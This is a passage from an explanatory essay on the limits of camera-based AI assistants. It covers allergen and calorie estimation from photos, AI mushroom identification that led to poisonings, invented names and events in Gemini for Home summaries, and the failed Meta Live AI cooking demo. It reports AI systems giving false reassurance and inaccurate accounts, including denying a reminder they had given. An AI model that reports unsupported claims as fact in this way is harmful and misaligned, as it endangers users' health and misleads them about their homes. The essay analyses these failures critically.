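A photograph of a chicken korma shows rice, chicken and a pale, smooth sauce. Some cooks thicken the sauce with ground almonds or cashews and others with cream or coconut, and the results can look alike. If someone with a nut allergy shows the plate to an embodied assistant and asks whether it is safe, the assistant cannot tell from the picture. The food may not show how it was made, just as leftovers may not show what temperatures they were kept at. But somebody usually knows the recipe, and packaged food has a printed ingredient list.

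### Ingredients that leave no visible trace

A camera can recognize an almond by its shape and skin, but grinding destroys both. Milk protein barely changes the colour of bread dough, sausage meat or mashed potato. Oil soaks into fried rice and aubergine, so a difference of a tablespoon is hard to see.

Cross-contact, in which a shared knife, fryer or spoon carries traces of one food into another, is even harder to detect. Some people with a peanut allergy react to a few milligrams of peanut protein, and one peanut contains about 200 milligrams. A fiftieth of a peanut spread through a meal can therefore cause a reaction, and a photograph of the meal would not show it.

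A vision-language model can still produce an ingredient list, because it has learned what dishes usually contain. If it recognizes a green sauce as pesto, it can list pine nuts and Parmesan without seeing either, and it will often be right. But many jars of pesto contain cashews, and vegan versions leave out the cheese. An assistant that relied on the typical recipe would wrongly tell someone who can eat pine nuts but not cashews that a jar containing cashews was safe.

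A photograph can show that the korma contains nuts if there are flaked almonds on top, just as it can show that rice has spoiled if there is visible mould. But a smooth sauce may contain nuts that the photograph doesn't show.

### What ChatGPT-5 gained from an ingredient list

Researchers can measure how much a photograph leaves out by comparing a model's calorie estimate with a known recipe. Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues (2025) did this for 195 dishes in *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*. They took 96 from the recipe site Allrecipes and 74 from SNAPMe, a research collection of Americans' meal photographs. Nutritionists cooked and weighed the other 25.

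ChatGPT-5 estimated each dish four times, in a fresh chat each time. It first had only the photograph. It then had the photograph with details that are hard to see: the type and amount of fat and sweetener, the fat content of dairy products, and the type of meat. Next it had the photograph with a full list of ingredients and amounts, and finally the list without the photograph. The average errors, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low, were as follows:

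| Information supplied | Energy (kcal) | Fat (g) | Protein (g) | Carbohydrate (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 123 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Photograph and hard-to-see details | 92 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| Photograph and full ingredient list | 53 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Full ingredient list only | 67 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

The hard-to-see details reduced the energy error by a quarter and the fat error by about a third but hardly changed the protein error, as one would expect if the model had been guessing how much oil and butter the cook used. Fat supplies 9 kcal per gram, so the 2.8 g reduction in fat error corresponds to about 25 kcal, close to the 31 kcal reduction in energy error. This comparison is approximate, because an overestimate of one nutrient can cancel an underestimate of another.

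The reference values varied in accuracy. Nutrition figures on Allrecipes often did not match the portion pictured, and some SNAPMe users had entered wrong quantities. The 25 weighed meals avoid most of this problem and show the same pattern, with the energy error falling from 75 to 52 and then to 29 kcal.

The photograph also sometimes helped the model determine whether the listed weights were for raw or cooked ingredients. Removing it raised the error for the Allrecipes dishes and the weighed meals, but not for the SNAPMe meals, where the error was 46 kcal with the photograph and 43 without it. Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that SNAPMe's orderly ingredient entries were easier to interpret than Allrecipes' more narrative ones.

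The researchers had also instructed ChatGPT-5 to make no assumptions, to describe only what the image and data showed, and to mark estimates as estimates. A model cannot give a figure for the butter in a sauce without breaking the first two instructions, though it can still label the figure as an estimate.

### Errors that come from portion size

The full ingredient list included amounts, so the drop from 92 to 53 kcal combines the effect of knowing the ingredients with the effect of knowing the portion size. Unlike a hidden ingredient, portion size can be partly judged from a photograph, using evidence such as the width of the plate or the length of a fork. But a photograph loses depth, and ChatGPT-5 made its largest errors on food in bowls.

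*Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on photographs of meals in small, medium and large portions, with the large portion three times the size of the small one. With simple prompts, the models estimated a typical serving whatever the actual portion size. The final prompt told them to compare the food with other objects in the picture, but they still underestimated large portions, with ChatGPT-4o estimating a 480 g lentil curry at 255 g.

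More recent models have the same trouble with ingredients that a photograph doesn't show, such as the salt in soy sauce and stock. Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026), in *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images*, gave three Claude models thousands of photographs of Japanese meals, American meals and packaged foods. The median error for salt was between 34 and 64 per cent, depending on the model and the set of photographs. For packaged food the models estimated salt per 100 g, so portion size cannot explain the error there.

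Nakagawa and Yamamoto nevertheless name portion size as the main source of error in the energy estimates. They cite the fact that for 79.5 per cent of the Japanese meals, the model's energy figure was within 10 kcal of what its own figures for protein, fat and carbohydrate implied. This shows that the model's arithmetic was consistent, but not that it had the composition right. If a model leaves out two tablespoons of oil, its fat and energy figures will both be too low but still consistent with each other.

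Telling a model what is in a meal has improved its energy estimates more than using a better model has. On SNAPMe photographs, ChatGPT-5 had an average error of 133 kcal from the image alone and 46 kcal when it was also given the ingredients and amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, had an error of 117 kcal on a larger set of SNAPMe photographs.

### Why a good calorie estimate is not an allergen check

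None of these studies asked a model whether a meal contained an allergen, and their results apply only partly to that question. An error of 50 kcal hardly matters to someone keeping a food diary, and errors in different meals partly cancel out over a week. The answer to an allergen question is yes or no and can depend on milligrams of the allergen, and one wrong "no" may put a person in hospital.

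Misidentifying the dish is one danger. In the study by Fridolfsson and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook scrambled eggs for pasta and estimated almost 19 times the true amount of carbohydrate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook falafel for meatballs. For someone with an egg allergy, failing to recognize the eggs would be more dangerous than the wrong carbohydrate estimate. Newer models make such mistakes less often, but identifying a dish correctly doesn't reveal its recipe.

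*CP-BayesNE* (Tong, Ono and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses conformal prediction to keep several candidate dishes instead of choosing one. On photographs from 256 food categories, its sets held 5.8 dishes on average and included the right dish 94 per cent of the time. An assistant could use such a set to warn about every allergen that any candidate commonly contains. Tong and colleagues caution that having the right dish in the set does not guarantee the right nutrients. It does not settle whether the meal contains nuts either, because a set containing only korma can be correct without showing whether the sauce was thickened with them.

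Their system also uses a person's past meals to choose between candidates, which reduced errors in estimated nutrient content by 4.0 to 6.6 per cent. These meals still provide only a base rate, though a more personal one. Someone who has eaten forty nut-free curries at home may be asking about tonight's curry because it came from a restaurant.

Scores for ingredient recognition can hide the problem altogether. *A Fine-Tuned Multimodal AI Chatbot for Dietary Health and Nutrition, Purrfessor* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes Purrfessor, a meal chatbot built on an older open model. Its ingredient lists scored 0.90 out of 1 for similarity to lists made by people. Those people were labelling pictures from an image search, so their lists could not reliably include hidden ingredients either. Even a perfect score would show only that the chatbot's lists matched theirs. In the same evaluation,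 56 per cent of the chatbot's responses contained minor inventions, such as garnishes that were not visible.

The wording of a request can change whether a model abstains. Nakagawa and Yamamoto gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 photographs of 300 packages taken from the front, with the nutrition label out of view. When directed to the label, the model returned no value for 298 of them. When told to ignore all text and estimate from appearance, it gave numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave a number in every case, and for 17.7 per cent of the packages the number was 280 kcal. If an assistant answers "Are there nuts in this?" by looking for an ingredient list, it is therefore more likely to detect that the list is missing than if it judges the food by its appearance.

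### Labels and portable sensors

An ingredient list is far better evidence than a picture of the food, and a phone can read one aloud or search it for "casein" when the user asks about milk. But labels can be wrong. Undeclared allergens are among the most common reasons for food recalls in the United States, often because a product went into the wrong packet or a supplier changed an ingredient. An assistant that has read the label can truthfully report that the label lists no nuts, name the product and batch, and check for a recall. In a restaurant, it can suggest asking the kitchen what thickens the sauce and whether the fryer is shared.

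Another option is to test the food. Some portable allergen sensors use antibodies, proteins that bind to one particular allergen. The user puts a small piece of food in a capsule, which grinds it with a liquid, and the device reports whether the antibodies bound to the allergen. The result applies only to that piece and that allergen.

How much it reveals about the rest of the plate depends on how evenly the allergen is spread. If the cook stirred ground almonds into a sauce, almost any spoonful of the sauce will contain some. If a few fragments of peanut fell in from another dish, most spoonfuls will contain none. Suppose that k fragments are scattered at random through a meal of mass M, and the user tests a sample of mass s. The probability that the sample misses all of them is

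(1 − s/M)^k.

If a 400 g meal contains five fragments, the chance that a 2 g sample misses all of them is 0.995⁵, or about 97.5 per cent. Ten such samples, 20 g in all, still miss every fragment 77 per cent of the time. A positive result is a good reason not to eat the meal, but a negative one cannot rule out cross-contact. Testing more of the meal makes a miss less likely, but the capsule destroys the food it tests.

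The electronic nose from Berkeley senses gases above the food, so nobody has to take a sample. But allergens are proteins, which barely evaporate, so such a device can only detect them indirectly, through the smell of the food that contains them. A trace of peanut protein in a strongly spiced curry may give it little to detect.

### A man in Nara asks about his mushrooms

A person who picks wild mushrooms has no label or cook to consult. SoraNews24, an English-language Japanese news site, reports that on 3 November 2025 a man in his 70s was gathering mushrooms in Shimokitayama, a village in Japan's Nara Prefecture, and found some that looked to him like shiitake or oyster mushrooms. The next day he took them to a botanical garden to have them checked, but the staff were unavailable, so he sent a phone photo of them to an AI. It replied, "They're either shiitake or oyster mushrooms and are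 edible."

He grilled and ate them. About half an hour later he began to vomit. He went to hospital and was expected to recover fully. The prefectural natural history museum and the city health authority in neighbouring Wakayama identified the mushrooms as tsukiyotake, a poisonous species that people often mistake for edible ones. Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety warns that cooking, canning and freezing do not destroy mushroom toxins.

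### What a photograph from above omits

Claypool (2024), in *Mushrooming Risk*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, explains that a photograph of the top of a cap will almost never identify a species with any confidence. Foragers also look underneath the cap, at the stem and its base, and at what the mushroom is growing on. They check whether the flesh changes colour when cut, and they smell it. Chinese specialists add some examples in 张 (2026), in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report from the state broadcaster CCTV whose title calls AI identification "extremely unreliable". Together with the details about tsukiyotake from SoraNews24, they show what a picture from above can miss:

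| Feature | What it can reveal | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | Tsukiyotake has a raised band just under the gills | Turn the mushroom over |
| Inside of the mushroom | Tsukiyotake often has a very dark spot, but not always | Cut it open |
| Base of the stem | A deadly amanita grows from a cup of tissue; the edible white termite mushroom has a long root instead | Dig up the whole mushroom |
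| What it grows on | Some species grow on soil and others on particular kinds of wood | Note it before picking |
| Bruising | Some species change colour when cut | Cut the flesh and wait |
| Glow | Tsukiyotake glows faintly at night | Look at it in the dark |

A forager who snaps a mushroom off at the stem and photographs it on the kitchen table may already have lost the evidence from its base and surroundings. Age removes other evidence. Webcaps, some of which are deadly, have a cobweb-like veil over the gills when young. Claypool notes that the veil disappears as they mature, so taking more photographs of an old specimen will not reveal it.

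Most of these features can also justify rejecting a mushroom but cannot show that it is safe. A dark spot inside is a strong reason to reject a supposed oyster mushroom, but some tsukiyotake have no spot, so an assistant that asks for a photograph of the cut flesh should not treat the absence of a spot as permission to eat. The Wakayama health authority advises people not to identify mushrooms themselves at all, whether with AI or an illustrated guide.

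### Poisonings and warnings in 2026

Similar cases followed elsewhere. In July 2026, a family of three in China's Guizhou province fell ill after an AI tool told them that their wild mushrooms were non-toxic, according to 张. The same month, 宜良之窗's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU……遇事不决问AI？* (2026) reported that disease-control offices in several parts of China had warned people not to use AI to decide whether a wild mushroom was edible. By September, a man in Zhejiang province was in intensive care with kidney failure and muscle breakdown after using AI to check whether wild mushrooms were safe.

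杭州辟谣's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), from a fact-checking account in Hangzhou, compares the Zhejiang case with one that ended well. A woman in Hong Kong found an unfamiliar small crab in a dish of cooked seafood and asked an AI about it. The AI identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw the whole dish away. The article discusses why the same kind of tool worked for her and failed him. Part of the reason is that she had less to lose. If the AI had wrongly called the crab poisonous, she would only have wasted a plate of seafood. A photograph can give someone enough reason to throw food away, but it could not give him the proof he needed that his mushrooms were safe to eat.

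The fact-checkers also showed several AI tools the same photograph of a mushroom. Some said it was poisonous, some named only a genus, and some explained how to identify it, but all of them added a safety warning. One photograph is not enough to estimate an error rate, and users can't tell which answers are doubtful when every answer carries a warning.

In September 2026, South Korea's Rural Development Administration and the Korea Forest Service warned against using chatbots or photo apps to judge wild mushrooms. Only 17 per cent of the country's native mushroom species are confirmed as edible, according to the warning, as reported in OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification*. French poison specialists reported a jump in cases that autumn and suspect that AI identification caused it, according to *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom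 poisoning* (Yang, 2026). The cause is unconfirmed, since a good year for mushrooms also brings more poisonings.

The Korean figure points to a further problem, because correctly identifying a mushroom may not reveal whether it is poisonous. An AI that judges edibility from a photograph usually identifies the species from its appearance, then looks up that species' toxicity. As 张 puts it, the tool judges whether a mushroom looks like something, not whether it is toxic. North America has more than 5,000 species of fleshy mushroom, according to US Food and Drug Administration figures cited by Claypool, and nobody has tested the vast majority for toxicity. Even a mushroom of an edible species may be rotten or full of maggots, and some puffballs are edible only when young.

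### How often identification apps are right

Early tests found that apps missed more poisonous mushrooms than they recognized. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, published in 2023, tested apps on pictures of 78 specimens sent to Australian experts in 2020 and 2021. Picture Mushroom correctly identified 44 per cent of the poisonous ones, iNaturalist 40 per cent and Mushroom Identificator 30 per cent. For the death cap, which causes most fatal mushroom poisonings, the figures were 60, 27 and 67 per cent. The software tested is now several years old.

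A newer study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of almost 60 species. SGST's *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports that the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. Accuracy fell when the light was poor, when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, or when someone had already cleaned it for cooking. The tools calculate a ranked list of possible species, but the user typically sees only one name, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

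Users can seldom catch the mistakes, because people who could reliably spot a wrong answer would have little need to ask. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, German laypeople identified an average of two out of 12 local fungi and correctly judged the edibility of 36 per cent.

Reported scores for research systems are much higher. The best model in *Combination Ensemble and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for High-Accuracy Classification* was 97.36 per cent accurate, but all 24 species in the test were edible. A classifier trained only on those species has no label for a poisonous mushroom, so it would identify a tsukiyotake as whichever edible species looked most similar, unless its designers had added a way to reject unfamiliar images. Accuracy was lower for lookalikes in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN Architectures, Fusion Strategies, and Explainable AI*, where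 the best single model reached 89.35 per cent even though it had only seven similar-looking species to choose from.

### How accurate would be accurate enough?

AI models will surely get better at recognizing species, and they may already be good enough for learning the names of mushrooms on a walk, but deciding which mushrooms to eat requires a much lower error rate.

Suppose that a bag of shop mushrooms costs 5, and that a poisoning that requires hospital treatment is as bad as losing 20,000. These figures are invented, and including the risk of death would make the second far larger. Eating the wild mushrooms makes sense only if the chance of poisoning is below 5/20,000, or one in 4,000.

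Suppose people photograph 1,000 mushrooms, of which 100 are poisonous, and the assistant correctly calls 810 of the 900 edible ones edible. For no more than one in 4,000 of its "edible" verdicts to be wrong, it would have to reject about 99.8 per cent of the poisonous mushrooms. If it rejected 97.36 per cent, the best score in the study of edible species, about one "edible" verdict in 300 would be wrong, some 13 times the limit.

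The most important error to measure is calling a poisonous mushroom edible. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens, because it also counts harmless errors, such as confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones. Measuring the rate requires many poisonous specimens. If a tool makes no such error in n independent trials on poisonous mushrooms, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 per cent would therefore take about 1,500 poisonous mushrooms with no such errors. The tests above used about a hundred photographs or fewer per tool, and not all of those were of poisonous species.

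Better image recognition also cannot add information that is missing from the photograph. If 2 per cent of the mushrooms that look like this from above are tsukiyotake, even a perfect model will be wrong 2 per cent of the time when it identifies one as an oyster mushroom, unless it also has a view of the underside or the cut stem.

### An uncertain name followed by "edible"

The reply in the Nara case contained two mistakes. The AI failed to recognize tsukiyotake, which a better model might have identified. It also inferred "edible" from "either shiitake or oyster", which would have been unsound even if the mushrooms had been shiitake.

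Suppose that the model gave shiitake a probability of 50 per cent, oyster mushroom 40, tsukiyotake 6 and various other species 4. The two leading candidates are both edible, so it may seem not to matter which is right. But the chance of poisoning is at least 6 per cent, which is 240 times the one-in-4,000 limit. To judge edibility, a model has to add up the probabilities of all the poisonous species, including the ones it would never put first:

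P(poisonous) = Σ P(species) over all poisonous species.

If a model cannot distinguish between two possible species and both are deadly, it can still firmly warn the user not to eat the mushroom.

Shiitake and oyster mushrooms do not look much alike, as one online commenter quoted by SoraNews24 remarked, but the poisonous tsukiyotake can pass for either. The AI's uncertainty between the two was therefore a reason to consider tsukiyotake. Unlike apps that show a single name, the AI expressed some doubt about the species, but it expressed none about whether the mushrooms were safe to eat, which was what the man needed to know.

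The man had also guessed the same two names himself. SoraNews24 does not report whether he mentioned his guess when he sent the picture. If he did, the reply may have been based more on his message than on the picture, since such tools, according to 杭州辟谣, tend to fit their answers to what the user seems to want. An assistant can guard against this by naming the dangerous lookalikes of any species the user suggests.

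He also could not have tested the answer by eating a little and waiting. Tsukiyotake made him ill within half an hour, but the toxin in the deadly webcap may cause no symptoms for one or two weeks. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, warns that false reassurance from an app may delay treatment for people who have already eaten a doubtful mushroom. It cites the French food safety agency's advice never to eat a mushroom identified only by an app. The specialists in the CCTV report tell anyone with symptoms to go to hospital at once and take the remaining mushrooms or clear photographs. The photographs help a doctor work out which toxin is involved.

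The man in Shimokitayama had the right idea before he turned to the AI, which was to ask the botanical garden's staff. If the AI had told him that a poisonous species can look just like this one, and that he should not eat the mushrooms until the staff were back, he would have waited a day or, at worst, had to throw the mushrooms away.

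## Home cameras and smart glasses that reported events that did not happen

Home security cameras have long sent alerts such as "motion detected," and owners had to watch the video to learn more. Gemini for Home, which Google began releasing in early access in October 2025, uses an AI model to produce a written description of what the cameras recorded. People can read the description or ask questions about it, often without opening the video.

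The account can be wrong because the model misread something in the picture, such as mistaking a water bottle for a jump rope. It can also be wrong because it includes something that no image shows, such as the name of a person the model has no way to recognize.

### How a day of video becomes an answer

When a camera detects motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle, it records an event, and Gemini then writes a short and a long description of it. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, an event once labeled "activity or animal detected" might now be described as "dog barking and digging in garden". The short description goes to the owner's phone, where "Person seen" may change a little later to "Person rides bike outside".

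Every evening the app adds a Home Brief, an overview of what happened that day. The owner can also type a question into a search box called Ask Home, which searches events by their descriptions. Google suggests questions such as "When did the dog walker come by?"

Anything that happens out of view or does not set off the detector produces no event for Gemini to describe. Gemini can report nine kinds of sound, including breaking glass, but only after something visible has started a recording, so it will not mention a window breaking in the next room if nothing moves in front of the camera. The Home Brief also leaves out any camera on which the owner has switched off the Gemini features.

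Some cameras also store continuous video. Since February 2026, their owners have been able to save clips from the gaps between detected events, according to Google's release notes (2026). Someone who scrolls through this footage may find something that a search of the descriptions would miss.

The finished account does not show these gaps, because an afternoon when nothing happened and an afternoon when the camera had no power both leave no descriptions. In *Gemini for Home*, the post that launched the product, Google invites people to ask, "What time did the kids get home?" If the children come in through the back door at 4:00 and first pass the hall camera at 5:20, the assistant would be right to say that the hall camera first recorded them at 5:20, but wrong to say that they got home then.

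A "no" needs even more care, because it depends on the camera having been able to see the event. Take another of Google's sample questions, "Did the dog go on the couch today?", and suppose that the dog does so on half of all days. A working camera records it on 90 per cent of those days and never reports it falsely. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the dog was on the couch is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.09, or 9 per cent.

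If the camera was offline for half the day, and the dog is equally likely to choose any hour, the chance of recording it falls to 45 per cent. After the same empty search, the probability that the event happened is then 0.275/0.775, or about 35 per cent. An assistant that answers "no" on both days hides this difference. If it can check the camera's status records, it could instead report that it found no such event but has no video from noon to six.

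Google usually supplies a clip with the answer, so the owner can check it. In an example on a Google product page, someone asks how the dog got out, and the assistant replies that on Sunday morning, at 10:23, a dog jumped out of its pen. The clip below the answer is labeled "Dog moves toward playpen", which is a different event. But the same page presents not having to watch the footage as one of the product's advantages.

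### What reviewers and users found

A reviewer at 9to5Google, a news site about Google's products, used the system with Nest cameras for a couple of weeks in autumn 2025. Gemini correctly reported that he was in the kitchen cooking chicken, and it identified the make and model of both family cars. It also described his wife as placing a package on the porch when she was taking out the trash, and it began calling his leaf blower a rake halfway through the job. In another alert, it reported that he was loading a bicycle into the car, but the object was a disc golf cart and he did not load it.

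He considered most of the mistakes minor but found the summaries too confident. He also cited a more worrying case from The Verge, in which Gemini described a shotgun in the homeowner's hands as a "garden tool" and left a knife out of its summary.

SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* describes a week with a single doorbell camera around Halloween. Within minutes of being switched on, Gemini reported a person with a jump rope, who turned out to be a neighbour carrying a water bottle. It also correctly reported "Person in grim reaper costume walks by". The reviewer found the descriptions mostly accurate. Gemini made few errors on questions about past events, such as when someone had last walked the dog, though it answered slowly.

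Some users reported stranger mistakes. Tom's Guide's *Google Home acting "pretty creepy" as users report fake identities* collects posts from the discussion site Reddit in October 2025. One user's summary included the line "Michael was seen taking out trash", although nobody called Michael lived there and the user had never entered the name. Another user read that a friend, David, had come over and vacuumed the living room, which did not happen. A third summary described a man who lives alone with one dog as a woman named Sarah with two dogs.

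These are users' accounts, and nobody has published the footage. A moderator for Google asked for the "Sarah" clip so the team could look into it.

| Gemini's report | What the user says happened | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a jump rope is outside | A neighbour walked past with a water bottle | Misreading |
| Someone places a package on the porch | The reviewer's wife took out the trash | Misreading |
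| Ben loads a bicycle into the car | The object was a disc golf cart, and he did not load it | Misread object and unsupported action |
| Michael takes out the trash | Nobody called Michael lives there | Unsupported name |
| David vacuums the living room | David had not come over | Unsupported name, and perhaps an invented event |

When the owner who read about Michael questioned the assistant, it replied that the camera could identify faces that nobody had named, and reportedly added that it had seen Michael between 26 and 27 October. The extra detail made the story sound better supported but added no evidence. In another exchange, a user objected that the assistant had just given a false reminder about trash day. The assistant denied giving the reminder because "there is no record of it", treating the missing record as proof that it had not given one.

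None of these reports gives a failure rate. The reviewers did not count the alerts they received, and people are far more likely to post about a stranger in their summary than about a correct delivery notice. To estimate a rate, a tester would have to pick recorded events at random, compare each description with its video, and count misread objects separately from unsupported claims. The tester would also have to ask about hours when the camera recorded nothing, because a sample of recorded events alone would not show how the assistant handles gaps.

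Even a low error rate would matter in a daily summary, because one summary covers many events. If a household records 40 events a day and 2 per cent of the descriptions contain a serious mistake, independently of each other, the chance of at least one such mistake in a day is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a person could find most alerts accurate and still get a serious mistake in about half of the daily summaries.

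### Why the two faults need different remedies

A viewer can often tell the faults apart by checking whether the clip shows something the model misidentified. The clip with the jump rope shows the water bottle the model mistook for it, but the other clip shows nothing the model could have misread as the name "Michael." Somebody may well have taken out the trash, in which case the model described the action correctly and invented only the name.

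Better recognition is the natural remedy for misreadings, but until it arrives, a model that is unsure can use a broader word, such as "animal" for a cat it might otherwise call a raccoon. 9to5Google's reviewer noticed that Gemini already tends to be vague about objects it is unsure of. However, a security alert can be too vague to be useful. "Person carrying an object" would have been true of the homeowner with the shotgun, but it would not have made anyone look. "Person carrying a long object, possibly a gun" would be more useful, because the owner could rule out a false alarm in the few seconds it takes to open the clip.

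An unsupported claim needs a check outside the model that wrote it. Google's system can recognize faces that the household has saved, so software could allow a name in a clip's description only if the face in the clip matched a saved one. Otherwise, the software would replace "Michael" with "a person". The system could still misread one saved face as another.

Actions are harder to check than names. In the golf-cart case, better object recognition alone would have changed "bicycle" to "golf cart" but not removed the false claim about loading it. The software could require every statement in a Home Brief to cite a specific stretch of video, where a second model could look for the action. The second model may repeat the first one's mistake, so the owner still needs an easy way to play the clip.

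Errors in a description can also cause errors in later answers. If the only description of a clip of someone taking out the trash mentions a package instead, a search for packages may return that clip, and a search for trash may miss it. Correcting only the summary would not fix the search.

### What Google has changed since

Most of Google's updates have aimed to improve recognition. In December 2025 it improved the saved-face library and the system's ability to tell cats from dogs at a distance. In April 2026 it refined the event descriptions, which it says are now more accurate and easier to read. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reports further work in June on familiar faces and sounds.

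Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* that in November 2026 Google fixed missing event thumbnails and failed live streams on older Nest cameras. Google also refined Activity Zones, the parts of a view that an owner asks the camera to watch, to reduce false alerts on its newest wired cameras. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* that the same update added sounds to Ask Home searches. A bark can help distinguish a dog from another animal, but it doesn't show whose dog it is.

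Before March 2026, a camera search covered only past events. Live Search now lets Gemini check the current scene through the camera before it answers, for example to see whether the garbage cans are out front. This helps with the launch post's question "Did I leave the car door open?" if the owner wants to know whether the door is open now, but not if they want to know when it opened or who opened it.

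Pet Memory, which Google added in June 2026, creates a new risk that a camera will give an animal the wrong name. The owner enters a pet's name and type, and descriptions can then use "Fido" instead of "a dog". Google presents this as a way to reduce misidentifications, and in a home with one dog the name will usually be right. But if the system has only a name and the word "dog", it may also give that name to a neighbour's dog that wanders into the kitchen. The owner would then think the camera had recognized Fido, when the name was based only on which dog usually lives there.

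A camera's mistake can now set off other devices as well as produce a misleading sentence. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* (2026) describes automations that run when a camera detects an event the owner has described. Google's examples include "Raccoon near trash bin" and "Car door left open", and Google advises owners to describe only things the camera can clearly see. This is sensible advice against misreadings, but an automation may act before anyone has watched the clip.

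There is not yet good evidence on how much the descriptions have improved. The two reviews date from autumn 2025, before nearly all of these changes. In May 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini’s camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reported one Australian user's complaint that Gemini kept identifying cats as raccoons, which do not live wild in Australia, even though the user had set the location. It also mistook kangaroos and wallabies for people, though it sometimes recognized kangaroos. This shows that misreadings continued in at least one home, but not whether they had become rarer. A fair comparison would run the old and new versions on the same clips.

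### The steak sauce at Meta Connect

Glasses should have less trouble with missing footage because they go where the wearer goes. Meta's Live AI lets wearers talk with it continuously about what is in front of them. Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses* says the camera and microphone stay on throughout a session, and lists cooking help as a main use.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, introduced an improved version on 17 September 2025 at Meta Connect, the company's annual conference. According to Quartz, he told the audience that people could now use it for "about an hour or two straight". He then handed over by video link to Jack Mancuso, who makes cooking videos and was wearing the glasses in a kitchen on Meta's campus.

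Mediaite's *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Live Demo Implodes During Keynote at Meta Conference* includes a transcript of the demo. Mancuso started Live AI, and after four seconds it complimented him on his "setup" with soy sauce and other ingredients. He asked for help with a Korean-inspired steak sauce. The assistant had named soy sauce and sesame oil when he interrupted to ask, "What do I do first?"

The assistant did not respond for five seconds, so Mancuso asked again. It told him that he had already combined the base ingredients and should now grate a pear, but he had not started the sauce, according to *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo* (Lutz, 2025). He asked a third time and got nearly the same answer. The audience laughed, Mancuso suggested that the Wi-Fi might be at fault, and Zuckerberg moved on.

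The assistant could have answered his question without a camera. The first step of a recipe is the same whatever is on the counter, so "Mix the soy sauce and sesame oil" would have been a reasonable reply. He also asked three times what to do first, which meant he had probably not done it yet. An assistant without a clear view could have given that evidence more weight.

### What an overloaded server explains

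Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later rejected the Wi-Fi explanation in a question-and-answer session on Instagram. When Mancuso said "Hey Meta, start Live AI" over the loudspeakers, his voice started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had routed Live AI traffic there to a development server to isolate the demonstration from other users, and the simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* (2025) quotes him as saying "We DDoS'd ourselves, basically", a comparison to an attack that floods a server with requests. The problem had not appeared in rehearsal because fewer people were wearing the glasses.

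This explanation accounts well for the long pause and for why the failure happened on the day, but not for the assistant's claim that someone had mixed a sauce. An overloaded server might respond late or return an error, but overload alone does not produce a claim like that. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) points out that Bosworth did not explain the claim.

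Several explanations fit the transcript. The model may have received no current images and continued from the conversation alone, which would make its claim an unsupported assertion. It had just named two base ingredients, and if the system treated that interrupted reply as a completed step, the pear would come next. Alternatively, the model may have received an image and mistaken bottles and bowls on the counter for a finished mixture, which would be a misreading.

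UploadVR also suggests that the failing server may have replayed answers stored from a rehearsal, or that Meta may have partly faked the demonstration. A stored answer might have been accurate when first given, but it would not have been based on the bowl in front of Mancuso. To choose between the possible explanations, Meta would need to check which images reached the server, when they arrived, and what text the model received with them. The repeated answer does little to distinguish the explanations, because a model might repeat its earlier statement in any of these cases.

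Bosworth called the incident a failure of the demonstration, not the product. He may be right about the overload, which few users would cause at home. UploadVR's reporter had also found that Live AI worked as described, and a single failure on stage can't show how often the glasses make such claims in an ordinary kitchen. But a weak connection could also leave the assistant without recent images, and it should be able to recognize when this happens.

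Voice authentication, which UploadVR recommends, would stop one person's command from starting everyone's glasses. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) announce a new model in June with "enhanced visual perception", which would help if the assistant had misread the counter but not if no picture had arrived. To handle a missing picture, the software could timestamp each image and tell the model how old the latest one is. If it were more than a few seconds old, the assistant could give the first step from the recipe, or say that it had lost the picture and ask whether the soy sauce and sesame oil were already in the bowl.

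Even a current image is not always enough. Pausing a Live AI session turns off the camera and microphone, and after it resumes the assistant can refer to the earlier conversation. Meta suggests questions such as "How much salt did you say I needed for that stew recipe?", which the assistant can answer from its previous replies. But it may not be able to answer "Have I added the salt?", because if the cook added it during a pause, neither the earlier conversation nor a clear view of the pot would show it. The assistant should explain that it was not watching during the pause and suggest tasting the stew.

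## Sensor logs asked for something they never recorded

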